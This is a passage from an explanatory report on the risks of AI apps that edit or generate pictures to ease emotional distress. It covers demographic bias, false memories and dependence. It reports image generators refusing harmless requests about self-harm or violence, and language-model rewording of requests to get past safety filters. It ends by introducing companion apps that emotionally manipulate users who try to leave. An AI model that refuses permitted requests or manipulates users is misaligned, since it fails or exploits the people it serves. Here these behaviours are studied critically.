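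The emotion-predicting network classified 50% of the finished pictures as matching the target emotion, compared with 5% when the software did not use the network to check its edits. But the network's predictions match human labels for only 73% of its own test pictures, and 30 attempts give the software many chances to produce a picture that the network misclassifies. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that using this network to evaluate the results favours their system. When people chose between an EmoEditor picture and one from a rival method, they preferred EmoEditor's 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. That result includes only the 27% of online participants who passed the attention checks. A developer who quoted only the rise from 5% to 50% would make the system sound far better than it seemed to viewers.

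EmoEditor can lose much of the original image when it searches for an emotional effect. In one failed edit, meant to make a boy look sad, it distorted his small face. In another, meant to turn an angry tiger into a picture that inspires awe, it replaced the tiger with a rocky coast of roughly the same shape. It also turned a forest fire into a campfire under a starry sky, which Lin and colleagues present as a success. That edit may work as a decorative picture, but someone who lost a home in the fire could find it grotesque.

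### How calmer can come to mean older or paler

Gebhardt and colleagues inspected all 268 edited pictures from the feed study and noticed that the software had made some faces look older, altered some skin tones, and made some people look less attractive by Western standards. They did not count these changes or say whether skin more often became lighter or darker.

Their explanation starts with the ratings. Suppose raters found pictures of young people more exciting, on average, than pictures of old people. The network would correctly learn that signs of age predict low arousal ratings. When an image is then edited to lower its predicted arousal, the gradient points towards wrinkles and grey hair, and the diffusion model draws them. The same can happen with skin tone if, for example, a collection includes many dark-skinned people in scenes of war and few at parties. This can happen without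 anyone intending it, even if the network never receives a label for age or race.

The ratings came largely from Western populations, so the editor may also apply one culture's idea of calm to everyone. EmoEditor has a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues created part of its training data using stock instructions, such as adding fireworks for excitement and balloons for amusement, which a language model wrote and human annotators ranked. Fireworks may terrify someone who has lived through shelling. White chrysanthemums look peaceful to many people, but in much of East Asia they suggest a funeral.

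Gebhardt and colleagues blame the emotional ratings rather than the diffusion model, but they did not test this, and newer evidence suggests that the image model may also contribute. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested three recent image editors that had no emotional target. They used 84 portraits, one for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, and gave each editor 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a politician or as someone who needs ongoing medical care. None mentioned race, ethnicity, skin tone or gender.

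People had lighter skin than in the original image in 62% to 71% of the 5,040 results, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The editors changed the person's apparent race in 14% of results for Indian people and 1% for White people.

AI models produced these scores and seem to have exaggerated the change. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone, the AI judges gave averages of about 3.5 to 3.6 for a sample of 500 pictures, while human raters gave the same pictures about 3.2. The human ratings did confirm that the change differed between racial groups. Brighter lighting may explain part of the lightening, since it affected many White people too, but it wouldn't explain why some groups changed so much more than others.

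The finding matters for an app like Ruth's because requests for softer or warmer light can also lead the software to lighten a face. As a partial remedy, Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, hair and nose shape, to each instruction. With the editor that had altered people most, this reduced the race-change score by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people, but by only 0.06 for White people, who had little to gain. It also made the editors less likely to carry out the requested change, another example of the conflict between effect and fidelity. Seo and colleagues object to leaving this remedy to users, because the people whose faces the software distorts most would have to do the most work. An app should therefore add the description itself.

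### Pictures that contradict or worsen what the user meant

Pinzuti and colleagues use the term *negative hallucinations* for generated pictures that contradict the user's emotional intent or intensify their distress. Their experiment had no filter for such pictures and relied on the model to follow participants' words. They report that some pictures had slight faults or were only vaguely connected to what the participant had said. They don't report how many pictures made someone feel worse, and they could have found the same average gain even if a fair number did.

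Such a picture can arise in several ways. The speech software may mishear a word. The original photograph may influence the result too much and leave a wound in a scene the user has just described as healed. The model may also do what the user asked and still upset her. If Ruth says her brother is at peace now, it could draw him pale and still with his eyes closed, and she may see a corpse. A filter that looks for blood would pass that picture, because nothing in it is violent and only someone who knows the situation would find it frightening.

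People react to generated pictures much as they do to photographs. For *Beyond traditional stimuli*, Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026) used three image generators to make unpleasant and neutral scenes for emotion research. In their first study, 65 young adults in Hong Kong gave the unpleasant scenes an average valence of 2.54 out of 9 and the neutral ones 5.81. Viewers can therefore feel distress even at a picture that looks artificial. Distorted faces and limbs were common, and the researchers often had to reword a request several times or repair the result by hand. Even then, one group's average ratings of scenes meant to be neutral ranged from 3.61 to 7.76. A live app has to produce the intended emotion on the first attempt, with no one to repair the picture.

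Pinzuti and colleagues recommend filtering emotional content, using software to check whether a picture fits the intended emotion, and letting users give feedback or opt out. The software check would catch some contradictions, but it needs a network that predicts emotions, and such networks make the mistakes described above. A simpler protection is to show the new picture small or blurred at first and let the user decide whether to open it. This adds a delay of a second or two and somewhat weakens the effect. Ruth should also be able to dismiss a bad picture with one touch, and the app should not automatically generate another in response.

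### When a filter refuses a painful subject

Safety filters can block harmless requests from people who need comfort, because these people often talk about injury, death or self-harm. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how often image generators refuse requests that only sound dangerous. Depending on the system, the generators refused 4% to 35% of harmless requests that touched on self-harm and 1.5% to 86.5% of those that touched on violence. The team chose requests that were likely to trigger refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well behave differently.

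Systems that blocked more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and this tradeoff will probably persist even as the specific figures change. The system that almost never refused a harmless request gave a safe response to only about a fifth of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues also tried having a language model reword the harmless requests to get them past the filters. For the two topics they checked by hand, the new wording kept the original meaning in only 66% and 44% of cases. In Ruth's app, a change in meaning like this would produce an illustration of something she had not said.

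Refusing to make a picture can also hurt the user. One of the systems replaced blocked pictures with a black image. Someone who has just described a brother's crash may take that image to mean that they said something shameful, or see it as an omen. The editors that Seo and colleagues tested sometimes failed less visibly, returning a picture with the requested change missing or barely present. An app should explain that it couldn't make the picture and that the user did nothing wrong, and repeat the user's own hopeful words. If the user's words suggest that they may be in danger, the app should offer human help, whether or not the filter allowed the picture.

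### How a small fault rate adds up

A developer may report that 98% of pictures are harmless, which sounds reassuring. Suppose that the other 2% are upsetting and that a user sees 30 pictures in a session. The chance that all 30 are harmless is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, so the chance of at least one upsetting picture is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

Almost half of all sessions would include a faulty picture. To reduce that to one session in 20, the fault rate would have to fall to about 0.17%, or one picture in 585.

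A filter that catches nine out of ten upsetting pictures would cut the rate of such pictures from 2% to about 0.2%, and the share of sessions that include one to about 6%. But if the filter also blocks 5% of harmless pictures, about 78% of sessions would have at least one harmless picture blocked. A reviewer needs both figures because a developer can improve either one by making the other worse.

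These calculations assume that every picture carries the same risk, independently of the others. In practice, faults cluster, because the software always fails on some photographs and probably on some faces too. Fewer people would therefore see an upsetting picture than calculated, but those who did would see them repeatedly, and they may well belong to the groups whose faces the software handles worst.

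### An audit of the pictures

Reviewers can test for most of these faults before release. They should test the version that people will use, with its filters on, and judge the first image it produces each time, because picking the best of several would hide failures that users will see.

The test photographs should cover race, gender and age evenly. The set used by Seo and colleagues did this and is a good model, but it had only one portrait for each combination, so each racial group had only 12 faces. Including several people per combination would make the result depend less on one unusual photograph. Seo and colleagues also chose clear, front-facing portraits with calm expressions. People who want comfort will bring faded prints and pictures showing bandaged faces, hospital lighting and crowded funerals, so the audit needs such pictures too, from people who have agreed to this use. The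 spoken requests should include different accents and languages, and the ordinary things people say about death and injury.

Human raters should then see each original beside its edit and answer separate questions about how each picture makes them feel, whether the edit looks well made, and what has changed. With a single overall score, a picture could rate well for its pleasant mood even if the face is wrong. The raters should come from the same range of groups as the people in the pictures, and some should know the person shown, because a stranger may miss subtle errors in a face that a sister would notice. If the developer also uses software to score the pictures, that software should not be the network that helped make them.

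To measure demographic drift, the reviewer compares apparent age, skin tone, race and gender before and after editing, and reports the change for each group. Gebhardt and colleagues call for this kind of audit before anyone releases such software to consumers. An editor that lightens some people's skin and darkens others' could show an average change of zero, so the report should also give the average size of the change, regardless of direction. Skin tone measurements should account for any change in the lighting of the whole picture.

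A control edit helps to find the cause of unintended changes, such as lighter skin. The tester runs the same photographs through the same software with the emotional setting at zero. If skin lightness rises by six points with the emotional target and by four without it, the image model accounts for most of the change, and better emotional ratings would not fix it.

The report should also describe the worst results, because averages hide them. Suppose 98 of 100 pictures raise a user's rating by half a point and the other two lower it by two points. The average gain is (49 − 4) ÷ 100 = 0.45, only slightly below the 0.5 it would be if all 100 had raised the rating. The reviewer should ask what share of pictures made people feel worse, how that share differs between groups, and what the worst 1% look like. Some faults should block release whenever they occur, such as an edit that adds an injury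 or makes a living person look dead.

Finding rare faults takes a large test. If 150 pictures produce no upsetting result, the true rate could still be about 2%, enough to spoil almost half of all sessions. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.17%, a tester would need about 1,750 pictures in a row without a failure. Few small developers will manage that with human raters, and raters who look at hundreds of distressing pictures also need protection. A developer who can run only a small test should show fewer pictures per session and keep the edits mild. Developers should repeat the audit whenever the image model, the filter or the emotional target changes, and give users a way to report a bad picture without having to let the company keep it.

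## False memories and feelings that no longer fit the facts

An edited picture can mislead the person who asked for it even if it passes every test for faults. Suppose Ruth's app shows her brother resting in warm light, with most of the tubes edited out. She may feel relieved that night, while he is still badly hurt and needs her to visit. A year later, she may remember the ward as the app drew it.

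### An experiment with edited versions of familiar pictures

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested whether edited pictures change what people remember of the originals. They randomly assigned 200 adults in the United States to four groups. Everyone looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second set of pictures. One group saw the same photographs again. The others saw AI-edited versions, five-second videos generated from the originals, or five-second videos generated from the edited versions. The edits affected 12 of the 24 pictures and included changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle and altering the time of day.

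Participants then answered a question about each original, such as whether the bride had been smiling, while looking at a copy with that detail covered. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and the team counted each wrong answer as a false memory. The averages for the 12 pictures were:

| Second set | False memories | Correct answers | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
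| Original photographs | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

Edited photographs added about 1.5 false memories per person, and videos of edited photographs added about 2.4. Only people who saw videos of edited photographs were significantly more confident in their false memories than the group that saw the originals twice.

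Edits to people produced the most false memories, but the rise was steepest for edits to surroundings. Wrong answers about surroundings rose from 9.5% with the originals to 24.8% with edited photographs and 33.3% with videos made from those photographs. The last figure is 3.5 times the first, although the article's text gives the increase as 2.2 times.

Users tend to regard these edits as safe. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to edit personal photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier. Participants cared more about matching how the event had felt than about accuracy. They generally refused to change faces but altered the surroundings freely. Changing only the light and the walls in Ruth's picture would preserve her brother's likeness but might still change her memory of the room.

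The experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues has several limits. The photographs showed strangers, and the memory test came only minutes later. The team told participants that they would be giving feedback on a filter, so some may have answered about the filtered picture by mistake. Participants did not edit the pictures themselves, whereas Ruth would. The researchers suspect that people eventually forget which edits they made, but did not test this.

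### Can a picture change someone's memory of their own life?

In a 2002 experiment by Wade and colleagues, 20 people saw a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. Over three interviews, they also practised imagining the ride, and half came to remember some or all of it. According to Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026), the picture itself accounted for less than a third of the false memories. Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the invented event.

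Ruth's app is closer to this procedure than to a quick look at edited pictures, because she describes a hopeful scene aloud before she sees it. If she uses the app every night, she also rehearses the scene many times. But she knows she asked for the edit, whereas the people in the balloon study believed the photograph was real.

Text alone can distort memory. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, told 436 people about film remakes that did not exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. On average, people falsely remembered 49% of them, and deepfake clips produced no more false memories than short written descriptions. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a video and later read an AI summary of it. Of those who read an accurate summary, 84% remembered the tested detail correctly, compared with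 45% of those who read a misleading one. IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026) adds that the detail was a traffic sign in an animation of a car hitting a pedestrian, which the 331 participants had watched a day or two before reading the summary.

A chatbot's questions can have a similar effect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied witnesses who watched a crime video and were then interviewed by a chatbot. IT之家 reports that such witnesses formed three times as many false memories as a comparison group. An app that asks Ruth "Was the nurse smiling?" could therefore plant a detail before it draws anything. Asking what she remembers would be safer.

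Some researchers think the danger is smaller than these figures suggest. *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) makes this argument using data collected to replicate a famous study in which psychologists persuaded people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. Pertzov, Loftus and Verschuere, in *The misinformation effect*, confirm that misleading statements make people less accurate at reporting a traffic sign, but note that researchers still disagree about why. Demand effects may explain part of the drop in accuracy. There is good evidence that edited pictures change what people report within minutes, but much weaker evidence that they permanently replace someone's memory of an important event.

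A general warning label does not solve the problem. All four groups in the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues saw a label saying the pictures were enhanced, and the edits still produced false memories. The study had no unlabelled group, so we can't tell whether the label helped a little. IT之家 reports that telling people AI had written the accident summary did not protect them either. The mark proposed for Ruth's app, which lists the changes, might work better, but none of these experiments tested one like it.

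### Illustrations and records

A photograph can serve as a record because its details depend on what was in front of the camera, including things nobody noticed. Ruth can use the original to check which of her brother's arms was in plaster. The details of a generated picture come from the user's words and patterns the model learned in training. If a woman describes her childhood kitchen, the model may add a kettle because many kitchens have one, so the picture isn't evidence that hers did.

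A generated picture of a lost memory can still be valuable as an illustration. *RemiHaven* (2025) describes a system to help older people reminisce with others after moving away from home. Its evaluation found that generative AI made reminiscing more engaging and made memories easier to record and share. The paper also warns that people may start to rely on AI instead of each other for emotional support and sharing memories.

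The system was not designed specifically for people with dementia, who face a greater risk of confusion. Someone with dementia may understand in the morning that a picture is an illustration, then take it for a family photograph in the afternoon. They may also be unable to say what is wrong with the picture. A relative who knew the place should check it first, and a real photograph of the same street or period may be a better choice. When the person needs a fact, a record is more useful than a generated picture. The MIT group that ran the false-memory experiment has also built memory aids that record parts of a person's day, so that the user can later ask where their keys are.

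People decide whether to treat a picture as a record partly by how it looks and where they find it. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying AI images looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. An app should therefore make illustrations look drawn or painted, store them apart from the user's photographs without a camera date or location, and caption them with text such as "Drawn from Ana's description in 2026". The caption should be on the image itself because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the history of an edit may not travel with the picture.

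### When an emotion fits its object

Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its object really has the qualities the emotion responds to. Fear fits a danger, guilt fits a wrong one has done, and grief fits a loss. The strength of the emotion matters too, so terror does not fit a very small risk. Whether an emotion fits is separate from whether it is pleasant or useful. A climber's fear may fit the drop below and still make a fall more likely.

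Suppose a viewer feels pity and alarm at a news photograph of a man with a shrapnel wound. Software then changes the picture to show a medic carrying him to safety, and she feels relieved, although nobody has rescued the real man. Her beliefs about him remain accurate and the harm is small if she treats the new picture as a wish, but if she begins to feel that he is safe, her feelings no longer fit his situation.

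Reappraisal can also make feelings fit the facts better. A nervous passenger who reminds herself that turbulence is normal replaces excessive fear with a calm that suits the real risk. If Ruth's brother is past the worst, as she said, some relief is fitting. But the participants in the Pinzuti experiment who said that a stranger in a photograph would recover had no way of knowing. An app that illustrates whatever the user says will depict hopes and known facts in the same way. Ruth's app could ask which parts of her description she knows to be true, and present the rest as hopes.

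Distraction avoids this difficulty, because watching a comedy gives the passenger no false information about the plane. *Effects of a Semantically Irrelevant Virtual Reality Experience on Memory and Emotion* reports an experiment in which people saw a house fire and then had an unrelated virtual reality experience. The experience made them feel better and did not significantly change how accurately they remembered the fire. The researchers caution that their recognition test may have been a poor measure of memory. Even so, the result suggests that relief doesn't always require changing someone's memory of what happened.

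### Does feeling better make people do less?

Unpleasant emotions often lead people to act, so a system that removes them may also remove a reason to help or protest. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, studied this in 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. In two of their six studies, participants (285 in one, 305 in the other) watched three minutes of news footage about Donald Trump, then rated their emotions, how successfully they had reappraised the events, and how much political action, such as protesting or donating, they intended to take that year.

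People who reappraised more successfully felt less negative emotion (correlations of −0.32 and −0.15) and planned less action (−0.28 and −0.22). We can't tell from these correlations whether reappraisal caused the differences, because people who cared less about the election may have found it easier to reappraise and also been less inclined to protest.

Ford and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 305 and 295 people. They randomly assigned some participants to reappraise a two-minute clip, for example by thinking that Trump's presidency would seem like "a blip" in 20 years. They told the others to let themselves feel whatever the clip made them feel. The political action scale ran from 0 to 88.

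| Average result | Reappraisal | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1 to 7), first experiment | 3.71 | 4.22 |
| Negative emotion (1 to 7), second experiment | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Intended action, first experiment | 16.54 | 14.94 |
| Intended action, second experiment | 16.93 | 16.55 |

Reappraisal made people feel better but did not reduce the action they planned. The reappraisal groups planned slightly more, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

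Ford and colleagues still argue that reappraisal reduced action indirectly, because it lowered negative emotion and people with less negative emotion planned less action. They estimate this indirect effect at 0.09 and 0.06 standard deviations, or roughly one point on the 88-point scale. They suggest that something else cancelled it out. For example, some people may have disliked being told how to think and become more determined to act. This is possible, but the experiments did not randomly assign people's emotions, so the link between emotion and action is only a correlation.

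A later study, *Political Is Personal* (Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar, 2026), found the same correlation in a five-wave survey of 1,188 people during the 2024 election. Those who managed their emotions successfully had better wellbeing but weaker intentions to act. A reviewer can treat the loss of motivation as a plausible risk but should not tell a developer that it is an established effect.

More direct evidence on guilt comes from an experiment by Feinberg, Ford and Flynn, described by Ford and colleagues, in which people made take-it-or-leave-it offers for sharing resources. Those asked to reappraise made more unfair offers because they felt less guilt. In a related experiment, people who reappraised accepted more unfair offers from others, presumably because they felt less outrage. In Ruth's story, the driver who hit her brother could use the same app to soften a picture of the injuries,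 easing the guilt that might otherwise have led him to apologise or admit fault.

None of these studies used generated pictures. The pictures in the Pinzuti experiment seem to have strengthened the effect of reappraisal on mood, so they might also strengthen its effect on guilt, but this is a guess. According to the podcast *This Election*, Ford's newer research suggests that accepting one's feelings and cultivating positive emotions may help people feel well and stay politically engaged. An app for distressing news could try that approach before offering to reinterpret the events.

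### The debate about drugs that dampen painful memories

Ethicists have discussed a similar trade-off since researchers began to study whether drugs such as propranolol, a heart medicine, could weaken the emotional force of traumatic memories. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, examined the idea in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). Kolber reports in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006) that some members feared such drugs would discourage people from coping authentically with trauma and tamper with their identity. They also worried that people would forget things they had a duty to remember and become hardened to the suffering of others.

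Kolber replied that many of these concerns rest on a controversial preference for our natural mental abilities. He argued that people have a deeply personal interest in controlling their own minds, which gives them "a certain freedom of memory". He accepted that this freedom may need limits when a court relies on someone's memories as evidence. This matters for Ruth because a crash can lead to an insurance claim or a prosecution, where her photograph may be evidence of her brother's injuries. The app should therefore never overwrite the original file or its date.

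Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The Normativity of Memory Modification*, considered what makes particular changes to memory acceptable, including whether a change would damage a person's self-knowledge or prevent appropriate moral reactions. Erler (2011), in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, rejected the Council's worry about identity but argued that editing memories can make a life less authentic, either by making it less truthful or by weakening the person's tendency to respond to past events when there is reason to. Both concerns apply to Ruth's app, which could change what she remembers of the ward and how strongly she feels that she should visit.

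The comparison with drugs has limits. In a later article, Erler describes memory editing as a direct intervention in the brain, which a picture is not. A patient who takes a dampening drug may still know exactly what happened but feel it less. An edited photograph may leave the feeling to fade by itself, but it adds false details, which makes it a greater threat to truthfulness than the drug. But it is easier to correct, as long as the user keeps the original and can bear to look at it.

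### When relief should come first

People don't have to feel every fitting emotion at full strength all the time. A woman whose mother died ten years ago has reason to grieve, but she doesn't wrong her mother by enjoying an evening. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder may know the facts and suffer far more than is useful. And some painful feelings don't fit the facts. Jill and Meg, the two patients in the deepfake therapy study, blamed themselves for crimes that other people committed against them. Blaming themselves less brought their feelings closer to the truth, even though the confessions they heard were invented.

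Relief also does less harm when nobody can change what happened. Ford and colleagues cite a study in which successful reappraisal was associated with worse psychological health among people whose stress was more controllable. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, since people who can fix a problem may be better off fixing it than getting used to it. However, developers should be careful about deciding that a situation is hopeless, since Ruth can still visit her brother even though nobody can undo the crash.

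Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that a therapist might show a trauma patient a series of pictures, each slightly less distressing than the last. They stress that the aim should not be to erase or completely falsify memories, and they have not tested the idea. A trial should check what patients remember as well as how they feel.

### Different rules for different pictures

An app should set stricter limits when the user has to rely on a picture to know what happened, or to decide what to do about it. This gives different defaults for four common kinds of picture:

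| Picture | Main risk | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined scene | Someone later takes it for a photograph | Allow it, with a drawn style and a caption |
| Stock picture | Usually small, if the viewer has no connection to the people shown | Allow edits within the terms of their consent |
| News picture | The viewer misjudges a real event or does less about it | Blur, shrink or delay it, but do not change what it shows |
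| User's own photograph | The edit distorts a memory or replaces evidence | Keep the original as the main copy and the edit as a separate illustration |

Blurring a news picture reduces distress without misleading viewers, because they can see that something is hidden. Replacing a wound with a rescue hides both the wound and the fact that the picture was changed. Invented pictures can also do harm when people use them to raise concern. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports that such images reduced support when viewers suspected they were artificial.

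When a picture belongs to more than one category, the app should apply the stricter default. For example, a news photograph may show the user's own street, or an imagined scene may show her late father at a wedding he never attended. Because software can't reliably determine where a picture came from, the app should ask the user, and treat any picture that looks like a real photograph as a record until she answers.

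## Recognising and limiting dependence

*Dependence* means reliance on a system that is hard to give up and that harms the user or weakens their ability to cope without it. Frequent use alone doesn't show that someone is dependent. If Ruth opens the photo app every night for a month, the developer may see a satisfied customer, while her sister sees someone who can no longer look at a photograph without help. Difficulty giving something up isn't enough either. A woman with poor hearing would hate to lose her hearing aid, but it does her no harm, and she wouldn't hear better if she practised without it.

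### Frequent use, useful reliance and dependence

| | Frequent use | Useful reliance | Harmful dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for opening the app | Interest, habit or a bad week | Help with a particular difficulty | A feeling that she can't cope otherwise |
| Reaction when it is unavailable | Mild annoyance | Inconvenience, then another way of coping | Panic, or repeated attempts to get it back |
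| Control | She stops when she means to | She keeps to the limits she set | She keeps breaking her own limits |
| Rest of her life | Much the same | The same or better, for instance more visits to her brother | Less sleep, work or time with people |
| Coping without it | Unchanged | Steady or improving | Getting worse |

A single sign is weak evidence of dependence, because a worried person may sleep badly with or without an app. A reviewer should look for several signs together, and for changes that began after the person started using the app.

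Researchers often blur these categories too. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. According to the review, relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder, but use becomes problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm.

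To count as psychologically attached to a chatbot, a person must want to stay close to it, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. The 12 studies did not show that users' bonds met this standard or amounted to an addiction. This is not evidence that addiction never happens, because the set of studies was small and incomplete, and the team had lost the records of its original search.

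The same users can easily be taken as evidence that a chatbot helps or as a warning about it. In one of the 12 studies, 90% of students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from it.

### How relief can turn into dependence

Dependence could develop in three ways, and all three could happen to the same person.

**Relief reinforces the act that brought it.** Ruth sees the hospital photograph, feels dread, and opens the app. The dread fades within seconds. Psychologists call this *negative reinforcement*, in which an act becomes more likely because something unpleasant stops after it. The next time she feels dread, she reaches for the app sooner. Quick rewards generally build habits better than slow ones, so the speed that makes these systems useful also makes them habit-forming, even when a slower option, such as spending an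 afternoon with her brother, might do Ruth more good.

**Ruth comes to feel unsafe without the tool.** After a few weeks, she may believe that only the pictures get her through the evenings. Since she always uses them, she never finds out that the dread would have passed anyway. Therapists who treat anxiety call this kind of aid a *safety behaviour*. A typical example is a man with panic attacks who won't leave home without a bottle of water. Reassurance seeking follows a similar course. Someone who fears cancer asks whether a mole looks dangerous, feels better for an hour, and then has to ask again. Friends eventually lose patience, but a chatbot will keep answering at any time.

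**Ruth gets less practice at calming herself.** Reinterpreting a bad situation is partly a skill, and people may lose skills that they hand over to software. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had used GPT-4 to help solve mathematics problems then did worse on their own than students who had not. Ruth's app carries less of this risk than many others because she has to find the hopeful interpretation herself before she sees a picture. A button that suggested one for her would make the app easier to use but remove that practice.

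Researchers have shown only parts of this account for AI systems. People in the Pinzuti experiment felt relief within seconds, but the experiment did not test whether that relief led them to use the system again. The idea that people come to feel unsafe without an AI tool is an inference from research on anxiety and reassurance seeking. Experiments support the loss of unaided skill in mathematics, but extending that finding to emotions is a guess.

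None of the experiments with generated pictures described so far, including the longer art therapy programmes, followed people who used a picture app on their own for weeks and then had to manage without it. They therefore can't show whether such an app causes dependence. The available evidence on dependence comes from studies of text and voice chatbots.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

The largest relevant experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything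 the person liked).

The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. The dependence scale ran from 1 to 5 and covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

The assigned groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Regardless of group, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use.

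Many summaries of the trial give a different result because Fang and colleagues originally reported, in March 2025, that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. Their revised paper no longer supports that claim, so developers should not use the earlier result to argue that voice makes an app safer.

The trial has other limits:

- Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot makes people more dependent than not using one.
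- People used it for only 5.32 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Someone who spends every evening with a companion app is in a very different situation.
- The team first measured dependence after a week of use, so its starting score may already include some effect of the chatbot. That score averaged only 1.45, which means that the trial mostly studied people with very little dependence.
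- People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent, but the team measured trust only at the end. Dependence may have led to trust instead of the other way round.

A parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang et al., 2025), used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. Data on this scale can show how common emotional use is, but without random assignment they can't show how it affects people.

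### Why heavy users can be worse off without the chatbot harming them

Heavy chatbot use and poor wellbeing can occur together for at least three reasons. The chatbot may make people lonelier, lonely people may turn to the chatbot, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both.

The correlation between chatbot use and loneliness can be misleading, because heavy users can be lonelier than light users even when the chatbot helps them. Suppose 20 people out of 100 have a terrible month, use a chatbot for 12 minutes a day and each end the month with a loneliness score of 3.0 out of 4. The other 80 have an ordinary month, use it for 4 minutes a day and score 1.8. If the 20 would each have scored 3.2 without the chatbot, it made all of them less lonely.

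Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for people's initial scores. This accounts for loneliness that was already present when the measurements began, but not for the effects of later events, such as a marriage ending in the second week.

Other findings make it plausible that distress often comes first. In the Israeli survey that Gawel reported, severely distressed users were more likely than others to seek help from AI. Dolan mentions a study in which people who tend to worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use. This tendency usually develops long before someone starts using a chatbot.

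Heavier use sometimes goes with better results. In a one-week experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent more messages to a companion chatbot had a larger fall in loneliness. The result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the number of words per message made no clear difference. It is also a correlation, so people may have kept talking because they felt the conversation was helping.

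To find out whether more use causes harm, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, for example by giving some people a daily cap. The MIT trial unintentionally did this to a small extent. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.35 minutes for people with text, but their outcomes did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence in the chatbot's favour, because two extra minutes a day may be too few to matter.

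### OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI looks for users who seem attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to this report's definition of dependence.

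Platformer calculated that the tiny share of users showing attachment still came to 1.2 million people, out of more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no newer estimate of attachment. At the same share, the number would be about 1.35 million.

OpenAI warns that rare cases of harmful attachment are hard to count, and it expects its figures to change as its methods improve. If 1,000 users in a million were harmfully attached, a detector that found 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly. More than half of its flags would be mistakes, and it would still miss 200 people who needed attention.

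The estimate is based on what people write in a week, so it misses anyone who depends on the chatbot but doesn't say so. This would be a bigger problem with a picture app. Ruth might say only one sentence about her brother each night, and it wouldn't show whether she could manage without the picture.

OpenAI also reports that a model update cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. This does not show that users became less attached. The standard for a good reply is itself uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies on sensitive topics agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

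### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Dependence can also benefit a company that earns money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave.

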